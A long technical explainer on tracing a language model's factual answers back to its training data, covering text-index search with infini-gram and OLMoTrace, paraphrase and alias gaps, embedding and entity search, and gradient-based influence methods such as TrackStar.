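Testing every possible span in the first step would be very slow. For an answer of 450 tokens, *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* estimates that this would require 97 million disk reads and take 20 minutes. OLMoTrace avoids this by looking up everything from a given token to the end of the answer. That full string is almost certainly not in the corpus, but the search finds where it would belong in the sorted list. One of the two entries next to that position must share with the string the longest beginning found anywhere in the corpus.

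Suppose the training text is the six-token corpus and the answer is "the club the river". In the sorted list, the answer would come just after "the club the band the club", with which it shares "the club the". The longest match starting from the answer's second token is "club the", which OLMoTrace drops because it lies inside "the club the".

The program estimates how rare a span is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training text. Five common words that each make up 2% of the text have a product of 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. Two words that each occur once per million tokens have a product of 1 in a trillion, so the program would select a rare two-word name over a longer phrase made of common words.

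Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens. The steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on a server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast disks.

In one OLMoTrace example, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool finds the same words in the training text. The user can open the document, and often the original web page, to check whether the source is reliable. This works well because the matching span contains the whole fact. But if the model writes that Celine Dion "has been involved in philanthropy", those words may match a page about someone else, and "played their first gig at the Boardwalk" could match a page about another Manchester band. A venue name alone gives even less to match, so an auditor should ask the model for a full sentence.

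Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rate the documents that OLMoTrace displayed. It judged 63.3% of the documents ranked first to be relevant, and 55.1% of those ranked in the top five. A document only had to be on the right topic to count as relevant, so some of the relevant documents may not support the model's statement.

Short matches are also common in text that a model has never seen. In their earlier work on infini-gram, Liu and colleagues took documents held back from the Pile and measured how much of the text before each token also occurred in the rest of the corpus. The median match was six tokens. OLMoTrace favours rare words and its spans are longer, averaging 10.4 tokens according to Liu, but it searches about 13 times as much text, which makes chance matches more likely.

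Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. Ai2 was less careful in its press release, which told users they could "verify the sources" behind a model's output. Researchers need other methods, such as gradient-based tracing, to estimate a document's effect on an answer.

### Which corpora and models are open to search

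Anyone can send queries to infini-gram over the internet. In June 2026, infini-gram's *API Endpoint* listed 13 indexes. Three of them cover the complete training text of OLMo 2 32B, OLMo 2 13B and OLMoE respectively, and each contains about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The others include DCLM-baseline, Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4.

infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* listed ten indexes in July 2026, covering about 83 terabytes of text. Seven contain the monthly web collections that Common Crawl, a public archive, released from January to July 2025. The indexes themselves, about 37 terabytes in all, are also available to download.

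OLMoTrace launched with the same three OLMo models, and Ai2 states that the tool can work with any model whose training text is accessible. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Ai2's announcement that it also works with the newer Olmo 3. Infini-gram's public list had no separate index for Olmo 3, so outsiders can trace that model's answers with OLMoTrace but can't search its training text through the public infini-gram service.

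Most leading companies don't publish their training text. Common Crawl is a partial substitute, since most public pre-training corpora draw heavily on it. A match there shows that a page was available to developers, but not that a particular developer used it.

Public access may not last. In June 2024, the infini-gram project gave nine days' notice that it would stop supporting its index of an older version of Dolma. An auditor should therefore record the name of the index and save the matching documents. Universities and non-profit institutions can run the infini-gram software themselves, but its licence does not allow commercial use.

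### Paying for the index, the query and the reader

An organisation builds an index once but pays to store it for as long as people use it. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* estimates that cloud storage for a suffix-array index of all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte of text, would cost $560,000 a month. If that index were six times as large as the text, the price would be about $93 per terabyte per month. At that rate, the 122.5-terabyte index of Yandex's corpus would cost about $11,400 a month to store, and the 31-terabyte FM-index about $2,900. The machines that answer queries would cost extra.

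A single query adds almost nothing to this cost. Infini-gram had processed more than 800 million queries by October 2025, according to Liu, and is free to use.

Reading the results can take much longer than searching for them. infini-gram counts 2,349,754 occurrences of "University of Washington" in RedPajama. At 20 seconds each, one person would need about 13,000 hours to read them, or more than six years of full-time work.

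Searching for a longer string returns fewer hits but may also miss pages that state the fact. For example, Vu and colleagues report that in the Pile's collection of web pages, "the ocean" occurs 284,689 times, "floating in the ocean" 580 times and "plastic bags floating in the ocean" only four times.

Searching for two names together is often a better compromise, but infini-gram's limits can make the result misleading. By default, it finds the two strings only if they are within 100 tokens of each other. If more than 50,000 documents contain one of the strings, it checks a random sample of 50,000. Suppose 2 million documents contain "Oasis", and 30 of those also mention the Boardwalk nearby. Almost half the time, the sample would miss all 30 and infini-gram would report zero. It marks such counts as approximate, and users can raise the limit to 500,000, which would make a miss very unlikely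 in this case.

Many of the remaining hits will mention both names without stating the fact. A page may say that Oasis rehearsed at the Boardwalk, or list the band and the venue in a history of Manchester music. Other hits will be copies of the same page. The auditor can read a repeated passage just once but should still count the copies, because models learn repeated facts more reliably.

An auditor can reduce the reading by taking a random sample. Suppose 5,000 documents mention both names, and 12 of the 100 sampled state where Oasis played their first gig. The best estimate is that 600 of the 5,000 do, although anything from about 300 to 1,000 is plausible. If none of the 100 state the fact, as many as 150 of the 5,000 still could. To be sure that none do, somebody has to check the other 4,900. A language model can do that work, as it did when Gu and colleagues discarded coincidental matches,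 but the auditor then has to check how often the model misclassifies a document.

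## What text search misses

An exact search misses any page that states where Oasis played their first gig in words the auditor didn't think to search for.

### Other ways to state the same fact

The invented passages below all support the fact, but a search for "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" would find none of them.

| Reason for the miss | Text in the corpus |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Oasis made their live debut at the Boardwalk. |
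| Alias | Liam Gallagher's band played their first gig at the Boardwalk. |
| Pronoun | They played their first gig at the Boardwalk. |
| Another language | Oasis dio su primer concierto en el Boardwalk. |
| Several documents | One page gives the date of the band's first gig. Another lists Oasis among the acts at the Boardwalk on that date. |
| Implication | Nobody at the Boardwalk that night had seen Oasis before, because the band had never played in public. |
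| Machine rewriting | Outside the old Boardwalk building, the guide told the tourists that the city's most famous band had first taken the stage there. |

An auditor can try to list the alternatives. With three names for the band, four for the club, five phrasings of "played their first gig at" and ten languages, that makes 3 × 4 × 5 × 10 = 600 queries. At 20 milliseconds each, infini-gram could count the matches for all of them in about 12 seconds. But someone has to write the queries first, and the search would still miss any phrasing not on the list. Searching for the two names near each other avoids listing phrasings and takes only 120 queries, but it returns more irrelevant pages. Neither approach works when a page uses a pronoun instead of the band's name, since "they" could refer to anyone.

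Text in other languages matters only if the model can use it. Gaber and colleagues found that very little carried over between English and Arabic, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, found clearer signs of transfer between languages that share an alphabet. They asked OLMo-7B, an open model trained mostly on English, about 1,197 facts in 12 languages, and counted the documents in its corpus that contained both the subject and the object of each fact as written in each language. The model answered 384 Catalan questions correctly even though the document counts for those facts were below the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The study attributes most such successes to English text about the same facts. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*,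 had traced facts in an older multilingual model back to Wikipedia and concluded that some had transferred between languages. An auditor who questions a model in Catalan should therefore search the English text too.

A search finds no page that answers the question when the evidence is spread over several documents. The model in *Connecting the Dots*, for example, identified Paris from thousands of distances. Sometimes the evidence is only a statistical pattern. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in an OLMo 2 model's corpus and found that larger countries tend to appear more often (a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and frequency). A model could often pick the larger of two countries by choosing the one it has seen mentioned more often, even if no sentence in the corpus compares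 them.

Machine rewriting makes text search less reliable. Besides the riverboat guide's version of Saint Petersburg's founding, Yandex tried a method that calls the city "a gray city" in one sentence and gives the founding date of "the gray city" in the next. Another method surrounds the correct date, 1703, with other dates from the period, such as 1712 and 1721. A search for "Saint Petersburg" near "1721" would return that passage, although the city wasn't founded in 1721.

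The rewritten text can also help the model most, yet an index of the original pages would contain none of it. In short training runs, Yandex compared repeating encyclopedia pages with mixing in rewrites and questions based on them. The mixture raised the score on a factual test from 59.5% to 66.4%. Yandex also rewrote about a tenth of its mathematical web pages in 19 formats each, which produced 115 billion tokens.

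### Searching for similar wording

*SoftMatcha 2* extends the suffix array, the sorted index behind infini-gram, to find near matches. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. The cosine similarity c of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. For a query and a passage of equal length, the overall score is

similarity = 1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000

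where cᵢ compares the words in position i. The score is never higher than that of the worst-matching pair. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the two pairs have similarities of 0.63 and 0.85, and the phrases score 0.62. The program also allows extra or missing words, and lowers the score more for an informative word than for "the" or "of".

Testing every combination of similar words would take too long, so the program builds up the phrase one word at a time. For "olympics gold medal", it lists words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It extends these with words similar to "gold", discards any phrase that doesn't occur, and then does the same for "medal". With two further shortcuts, each extra word in the query multiplies the number of lookups by 2.3 on average, instead of 5.17. Five extra words therefore multiply it by about 64, instead of about 3,700. In a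 corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds.

This can find many more matches for a badly chosen query. "Olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times in that corpus, but the search also finds "olympic gold medalist", which occurs 95,816 times. But it also returns "olympics silver medalist", with a score of 0.85. Words with similar vectors are often alternatives rather than synonyms, so a search for the Oasis fact could return a page about a first gig at another club.

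The gain was much smaller in a test on 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. The researchers flagged questions by the same 80% rule as Xu and colleagues, but with ten-token pieces. Exact matching flagged 338 questions. Soft matching flagged 36 more, and the researchers judged 29 of these to be real cases. For 18 of the 29, the corpus contained the question with small changes, such as an added comma. The other 11 had the same template with different numbers. A different number usually makes a different fact, so only the 18 resemble what a fact auditor is looking for, and they add about 5% to the exact matches. *SoftMatcha 2* also reports that the method can't match "U.S." with "United States", because it compares single words. For the same reason, it would not match "Oasis" with "Liam Gallagher's band".

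An embedding model, which turns a whole passage into one vector, can match passages that share almost no words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used one to search Olmo 3's training text for programming problems equivalent to those in two tests, then had a language model judge the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one equivalent in the training text, as did 75.9% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems.

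Standard methods for removing test questions from training text mostly look for shared strings, and they would have caught few of the equivalent problems that Spiesberger and colleagues found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the methods together removed 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP. The figures for facts could be quite different, because a programming problem counted as equivalent if it merely included the tested task, and because facts often contain names that a text must include to state them.

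Embedding search also takes a lot of computing, and somebody has to check its results. Only 28.4% of CodeForces problems had an equivalent as their closest match, so the researchers had to look much further down the list to reach 75.9%. They searched all of Olmo 3's later training data but only 1% of its pre-training text. Computing vectors for these 260 gigabytes took about two days on eight H100s (Nvidia data-centre processors), or 384 GPU-hours, each being one hour's work by one processor. At the same rate, Yandex's estimated 70 terabytes would take about 100,000 GPU-hours.

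An auditor can estimate how much a search misses by comparing it with a different kind of search. Suppose a word search finds 40 pages that state the fact, an embedding search finds 50, and 20 pages are in both sets. The word search found 20 of the embedding search's 50 pages, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the pages that state the fact, there are about 100 such pages, and the two searches together missed about 30. The number missed is probably higher, because a page that is easy to find with one method is often easy to find with the other.

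### Searching for the band instead of its name

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, dealt with aliases and pronouns by labelling the text before anyone searches it. They tagged words that refer to people, places and organisations in English Wikipedia with a unique identifier for each entity. The labels came from links added by Wikipedia's editors, a program that uses context to work out which entity a name refers to, and a second program that groups expressions that refer to the same entity.

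In an article about the American football player Josh Allen, for example, "Buffalo Bills" and "the team" get his team's identifier. "Buffalo" gets the team's identifier in one sentence and the city's in another. Similar labels for Oasis would separate the band from desert springs and include sentences that call the band "they".

Gottesman and colleagues compared searching by identifier with several string searches on 1,000 entities, using a language model to judge whether the retrieved passages really mentioned the entity. Searching by identifier found more correct passages for 66.3–80.4% of the entities, depending on the string search. At least 97% of its results were correct, however many they retrieved. That figure fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search for the entity's main name, and to 27% for a case-insensitive search that included aliases.

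Adding aliases made the string searches do worse in the comparison, apparently because aliases such as "The Queen City", one of Buffalo's nicknames, can also refer to other places. A search with aliases still returns everything the main name alone would find. It did worse because the researchers judged at most 100 randomly chosen results per entity, and the extra irrelevant results took up places in that sample. An auditor who can check every result should still include aliases.

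The comparison may also understate the value of labelling pronouns. Leaving out the program that labels them hardly changed the results, but Gottesman and colleagues point out that indirect mentions are hard to judge. One passage refers to Donald Trump only through "his Mexico City Policy", and the judge cannot easily tell who "his" refers to without the earlier text.

Labelling a web corpus this way would be difficult. Editors' links were the most useful source of labels, and ordinary web pages don't have them. The two programs took five days on eight H100s to label 3.6 billion tokens. At that speed, labelling the 17.5 trillion tokens of Yandex's first training stage would take about 4.7 million GPU-hours.

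### Pages that never reached the corpus

A page can also be missing because the developer filtered it out or never collected it. Yandex investigated this after finding that a small model with web search answered short factual questions much better than a larger model without it. The facts were evidently online, so either the corpus lacked the pages or the model had failed to learn from them.

Yandex retrieved useful pages for its benchmark questions and confirmed in training experiments that adding these pages improved the scores. When it then looked for the top five pages in its final corpus, it found only 35% of them. Yandex's filters had removed another 24% from the raw corpus, and the remaining 41% were not in the raw corpus.

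These figures count pages rather than facts, and a fact on a missing page may also appear on another page in the corpus. They probably describe the corpus before Yandex improved it, since the company gives the check as a reason for changing how it collects and selects factual pages. It used the retrieved pages only for this check, because adding them to the corpus would have meant choosing training text to suit the test.

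The check shows why an auditor needs the final corpus rather than the developer's raw collection. A search of the raw text could have found 59% of the useful pages, but the model was never trained on about two-fifths of those.

To select more factual pages, Yandex had a large language model label several hundred thousand documents and trained two classifiers on the labels, one with 0.5 billion weights and one with 8 billion. The classifiers scored similarly but often ranked documents differently. Training on documents that the larger classifier rated above 0.8 improved the language model most consistently, which suggested that the smaller classifier had been rejecting valuable text.

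Running the larger classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, or over eight days on 1,000 GPUs. Yandex therefore built a cascade that starts with filters that need less compute. These filters keep doubtful pages as well as promising ones, and the larger classifier runs only on the remaining pages, about 5% of the corpus. The cascade uses less than a tenth of the compute and keeps about 95% of relevant documents.

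Missing one relevant document in twenty does little harm when the aim is to train a model, because other pages often contain the same facts. It matters more to an auditor who wants to show that a corpus contains no instructions for making a pathogen, because the missed documents could include the only copy. It also matters when a name search is used to choose which pages a language model reads, because the model never sees the pages that the search missed.

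### What a count predicts

Even an incomplete search gives some idea of how likely a model is to know a fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by counting the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, such as Dante and Florence for the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of such documents rose from 10 to 10,000.

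People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder. A retraining experiment also supported the view that the documents caused the difference in accuracy. But many of the documents didn't state the fact. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of them, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained part of it. For example, a page might name the architect of the Chrysler Building but omit a detail the question relied on, that the building was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. If the same proportions held for Oasis, about 130 of 400 documents that mention both the band and the Boardwalk would state the fact.

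Document counts predict average accuracy across many facts much better than they predict the answer to any one question. In their study of 12 languages, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's count and the probability of a correct answer. In English, the cut-off that best predicted individual answers was 108 documents, and it was right 82% of the time. The model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done almost as well.

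Other factors matter too. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested more than 8,900 scholarly references and found that a model's size and the frequency of the reference's topic together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models, and 74–94% within a single family of models.

How a passage mentions a fact may also matter. Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the object predicted a model's accuracy better than the number mentioning only one, or the number of visits to the Wikipedia page. Among frequent facts, those the model answered correctly had a somewhat larger share of passages that named both explicitly. If models learn more from explicit mentions, the pronouns that a text search misses may matter less than their number suggests. The study didn't test this by changing the text, so a third factor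 could explain the pattern.

A count of zero is the hardest to interpret, and researchers often leave such cases out. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no matching documents because they thought a zero was probably an error by the program that identifies names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) also excluded zeros, partly for this reason. Their results therefore don't cover cases where the model answers correctly but the search finds nothing, which auditors particularly care about.

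Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, kept the zeros. They trained eight small models on English Wikipedia and counted the sentences that contained both the subject and the object, including known aliases. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions and fitted a curve to the answers:

P(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of matching sentences, and α is larger for models that learn more from each one. For the best model, which had 360 million weights and an α of 0.12, the curve gives these values:

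| Matching sentences | Predicted chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 62% |

The curve still predicts a correct answer 12% of the time when there is no matching sentence. Christoph and colleagues suggest that their simple matching may have missed some statements of the fact, or that models made educated guesses from related facts. Some of the 12% could also be luck, since the models chose answers from a list. The 12% figure also comes from a fitted curve, which is less accurate in some places than others. The same model answered 85.4% of questions correctly when there were at least 1,024 matching sentences, well above what the curve predicts for 1,000.

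### When the text is there but the model hasn't learned it

A search can also find a clear statement of a fact that the model never learned. Yandex saw this when it added its factual pages and their rewritten versions to a much larger corpus. Longer training runs didn't produce the expected gains on factual tests, and the models sometimes scored lower than after shorter runs. Yandex attributes this to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the training text. Going through the corpus more times didn't solve the problem, but rewriting a wider range of factual pages helped.

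A count of matching pages is more informative when given with the size of the corpus. Fifty pages about the first Oasis gig make up ten times as large a share of a corpus of 1 trillion tokens as of one with 10 trillion.

If the model names the Boardwalk but the search finds nothing, the auditor should try aliases, other languages and embedding search before concluding that the model guessed or worked the answer out. If the search finds 50 pages but the model answers wrongly, the auditor should read some of them to check that they contain the fact, since more searching won't help much. The auditor should then give the model the opening of a page that does contain it, to see whether the model can supply the club's name.

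## Tracing an answer back to training examples by gradients

A search may find 50 pages saying that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, but it can't show which of them affected the model. Training data attribution tries to estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. Most methods use gradients. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the model's error on some text changes as that weight increases.

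### Removing one page and training again

The ideal test, called leave-one-out, is to remove one page from the corpus, retrain the model from scratch and see how its prediction changes. Researchers usually measure the error, or loss, as −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the answer. If removing a fan page lowered the probability of "Boardwalk" from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss would rise from 0.69 to 0.92, so the page's effect would be about 0.22.

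Testing every passage this way takes one training run per passage, so testing all of C4, a fairly small web corpus by current standards, would take 365 million runs.

Even a full set of leave-one-out results would be hard to interpret. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that these results depend heavily on the randomness of training and tend to miss the effects of groups of examples, such as many pages that state the same fact.

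### The influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out result without any retraining. Frank Hampel developed the idea in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Instead of removing a page, the calculation treats it as counting slightly less in training:

1. At the end of training, the weights should be where the average error is lowest. There, the pulls that all the pages exert on the weights cancel out.
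2. If one page counts slightly less, the pulls no longer cancel and the weights shift. They shift further in directions where the average error rises slowly, because the other pages do less to hold them in place.
3. Multiplying this shift by the gradient for the question and answer gives the change in the model's error on that answer.

The resulting score is

influence = (query gradient)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (training gradient)

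The query gradient is computed from the answer being audited, and the training gradient from the page. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training error curves in each direction. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated leave-one-out effect. A positive score means that removing the page would increase the error on the answer, so the page supports the answer.

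Suppose a model has only two weights. The query gradient is (1, 1), and two pages have gradients a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 0.5). The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 4 and 0.5.

| Calculation | Page a | Page b |
|---|---|---|
| No curvature correction | 1 | 0.5 |
| With the Hessian | 1 × 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 | 1 × 1/0.5 × 0.5 = 1 |
| No curvature correction, gradients scaled to length 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| With the Hessian, gradients scaled to length 1 | 0.33 | 0.94 |

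Without the correction, page a seems twice as important as page b. With it, page b is four times as important as page a. The error curves steeply along the first weight, so the rest of the corpus would hold that weight almost still if page a disappeared. The second weight moves more easily. The last two rows add a step that many methods use to stop pages with large gradients from dominating the ranking. Without the Hessian, this scaling produces a tie. (With the Hessian, it comes after the curvature correction, which the method splits equally between the two gradients.)

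Nobody can calculate the full Hessian of a real model. With 8 billion weights, it would have 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method approximates it. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, but developers rarely train language models that far. When training stops short of a minimum, the curvature can be zero or negative in some directions, and the formula no longer holds. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work from 2022 showing that the standard repairs make the calculation possible, but the result no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect.

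### A keyword search as the benchmark

Researchers usually compare gradient methods with BM25, the keyword formula that OLMoTrace uses to rank documents. A passage's score depends only on the words it shares with the question and answer, not on the model:

score = sum over shared words of rarity × f / (f + k)

Here f is how often the word occurs in the passage, and k is typically about 1.2 for a passage of average length and larger for a longer one. Suppose a collection has a million passages, of which 1,000 contain "Boardwalk" and 300,000 contain "first". The usual rarity values are 6.9 and 1.2, so a match on "Boardwalk" counts almost six times as much as one on "first". Ten mentions of a word count only about twice as much as one.

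BM25 has been difficult to outperform. In their 2022 paper on tracing factual knowledge, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual Google model on facts it didn't know, then tried to recover the sentences that had stated those facts. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, BM25 did better than embedding search and TracIn, which multiplies gradients without the full curvature correction.

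In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 50 billion weights. They found that larger models rely on text with a more abstract connection to the output, according to *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), which built on their work. Grosse and colleagues ranked only a small part of the pre-training corpus, for a small number of outputs.

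### What a full ranking costs

Calculating a gradient for every training passage takes the most computation. Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking a whole corpus for one question takes about as much computation as pre-training the model. They therefore sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens, and went through them once. All the questions had to fit in memory together, so the researchers could use only about 80, and any more would have required another pass through the sample.

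*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* introduced TrackStar, which stores training gradients for reuse on later questions. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of text from C4 and ranked all 365 million passages. TrackStar compresses each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 by multiplying it by random matrices, which approximately preserves the products used in the influence formula. The 8-billion-weight model's rankings were still becoming more accurate at 65,536 numbers per gradient, but the researchers didn't have enough memory to store more.

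The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes, almost 80 times the 1.1 terabytes that an infini-gram index of the same text would need at seven bytes per token. Calculating the gradients should also take about as much computation as training on C4 once, which is half of what this model's training took, because it went through the corpus twice. A gradient index of the 17.5 trillion tokens in Yandex's first training stage would fill 9.5 petabytes at the same size per token, and storing it would cost about $885,000 a month at the cloud price used earlier for text indexes.

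An auditor should be wary of accuracy figures from small tests, because a method also has to work at this scale. The TrackStar researchers tested an older gradient method, TRAK, and scored each fact as 1 divided by the rank of the first sentence that stated it. TRAK's average score, out of a perfect 1, was 0.401 when each fact came with only 300 wrong sentences, as in earlier studies, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences.

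### Stating a fact and changing the prediction

The main test of TrackStar used 5,415 facts, in prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each fact, the researchers retrieved ten passages from C4, and a separate model judged whether any of them stated the fact. In a manual check, about one in eight of these judgements was wrong. The researchers also gave the finished language model one extra training step on each passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

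| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Embedding search | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was clearly better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the prediction about two and a half times as much as BM25's. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those TrackStar chose raised the answer's probability by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for sentences known to state the fact.

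The test measures how one extra training step on a passage would change the finished model, whereas an auditor wants to know what the passage contributed during training. The test also favors TrackStar, because TrackStar scores passages using the finished model's gradients, which largely determine the effect of an extra step. A good result therefore doesn't show that TrackStar found the passages that taught the model the fact.

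The difference matters most for facts a model learned early. A passage's pull on the score of a word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. Raising the probability of "Boardwalk" from 0.2 to 0.99 therefore makes the pull 80 times smaller. Scaling every gradient to length 1 doesn't fully solve this, because the pull from "Boardwalk" is still small compared with the pull from the other words on the page. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* suggests this is one reason TrackStar found fewer passages stating the most frequent facts than passages stating moderately frequent ones.

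Ruis and colleagues also found that the most influential documents often don't contain the answer. They ranked their 5 million documents by influence for 40 factual questions put to each of two models from the company Cohere. They then searched the top 500 documents for the answer, using another language model and manual checks. They found it for 55% of the questions in the model with 7 billion weights and 30% in the one with 35 billion. They attribute the lower figure to more obscure questions, such as the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened.

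Since 500 documents are only 0.01% of the sample, these rates are probably well above what chance would produce. They are hard to compare with TrackStar's because the sample may not have included a page with the answer, and because Ruis and colleagues chose questions so that each model got half of them wrong. Some of the documents they found gave the answer in Spanish or Portuguese.

For simple mathematics questions, the answer almost never appeared among the 500 most influential documents, even though many of the intermediate results occurred elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents often showed how to do a similar calculation. Documents that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence answers to other slope questions. Most factual questions had no such overlap, so an auditor can't expect one list of influential documents to cover many facts.

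### Influential passages that don't state the fact

TrackStar's results include several kinds of passage that a person looking for evidence would reject. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a politics professor named Alemayehu Mariam, and the next was a comment on a song about Addis Ababa by Alemayehu Eshete. Both link the first name with Ethiopia, which could help a model guess the city. For the fact that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage said that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which is unrelated to Disney but follows the same pattern of a place named after its founder.

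Other passages offer indirect evidence. When the model gave Dutch as the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. Some results are noise. The top passage for Cadillac's founding in Detroit was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and the film *Happy Gilmore*.

For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. Another 40% contained at least part of one of the names. In the Oasis example, such a passage might be about another band at the Boardwalk or about Oasis playing somewhere else.

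An auditor can also trace a wrong answer by using it in place of the right one. The TrackStar paper did this for 1,592 facts that the model got wrong, and found passages supporting the model's answer in 28.5% of cases. Many of those answers were also correct. For example, the model answered that Ricky Gervais was an actor, while the answer key listed comedian, and that Victoria Park was in the United Kingdom, while the key listed Australia. Both countries have a Victoria Park. Most of the other influential passages matched only part of the fact, which suggests that the model was guessing.

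### Deleting the sentences and retraining

To test whether highly ranked sentences taught a model a fact, researchers need facts whose source in the training text they know. Sindlinger and colleagues looked for such facts by retraining models without the sentences that should support them. They trained GPT-2-type models with 356 million weights, one on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia.

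The models ranked a list of possible answers, about 32 on average, for each of 7,731 facts. Each fact was worded three ways, such as "X was born in Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y", and counted as learned only if the right answer came first for all three. The analysis covered "corpus-supported" facts, meaning those whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences of the training text.

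For every such fact that a model had learned, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted all the sentences that mentioned both entities by name or known alias. If a name occurred in fewer than 30,000 sentences, they also deleted the sentences that mentioned it without the other. They kept such sentences for more common names, such as France, because removing them would have changed the corpus too much. They then trained a model from scratch on the remaining text.

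| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences deleted | 891,011 (0.61%) | 2,349,171 (1.20%) |
| Corpus-supported facts | 601 | 3,221 |
| Accuracy before deletion | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy after deletion | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Facts known before and after | 61 | 398 |
| Facts known only before | 52 | 261 |
| Facts known only after | 30 | 158 |

The Common Corpus model lost 46% of the facts it had known and the Wikipedia model lost 40%, but gains on other facts kept the net drops in accuracy to 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that deleting mentions of Warsaw, for example, could make the model less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic, so that Prague comes first. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since each model saw its text in a different random order.

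The model still got over half of the known facts right after the deletion. Random guessing can't explain this, because it would get all three wordings right for at most about 0.1% of the facts. A preference for common answers could explain some of it. The filter also missed any sentence that used an unlisted alias or a pronoun, so the remaining text may still have stated some of the facts.

### Whether the methods find the deleted sentences

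Sindlinger and colleagues concentrated on the 52 and 261 facts that had disappeared, because the deleted sentences had apparently mattered for those. They compared three gradient methods. GradSim makes no curvature correction. A slightly simplified version of TrackStar estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. K-FAC approximates the curvature one layer at a time, using each layer's input activations and output gradients.

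They ranked sentences by how much more each one supported the right answer than a wrong one, for example "Paris is in France" rather than "Paris is in Germany". Someone tracing the Oasis fact could compare the Boardwalk with the Haçienda in the same way. This should cancel out the influence of sentences that only make the model more likely to name any Manchester club.

At most 35% of the top ten sentences contained both entities for the Common Corpus model, and at most 26% for the Wikipedia model. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind and GradSim last. The test was easier than a real audit because the full corpus would have contained many more irrelevant sentences. The methods searched a sample of 5 million sentences, about 3% of either corpus, to which the researchers had added all the deleted sentences naming both of the fact's entities.

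The comparison used here put BM25 at a disadvantage, which may explain why it did worse than the best gradient method, seemingly contradicting the TrackStar study. Comparing "France" with "Germany" cancels out "Paris" in a keyword score, so a sentence that mentions only France scores about as well as one that mentions both France and Paris. BM25 improved substantially when it used the correct sentence alone.

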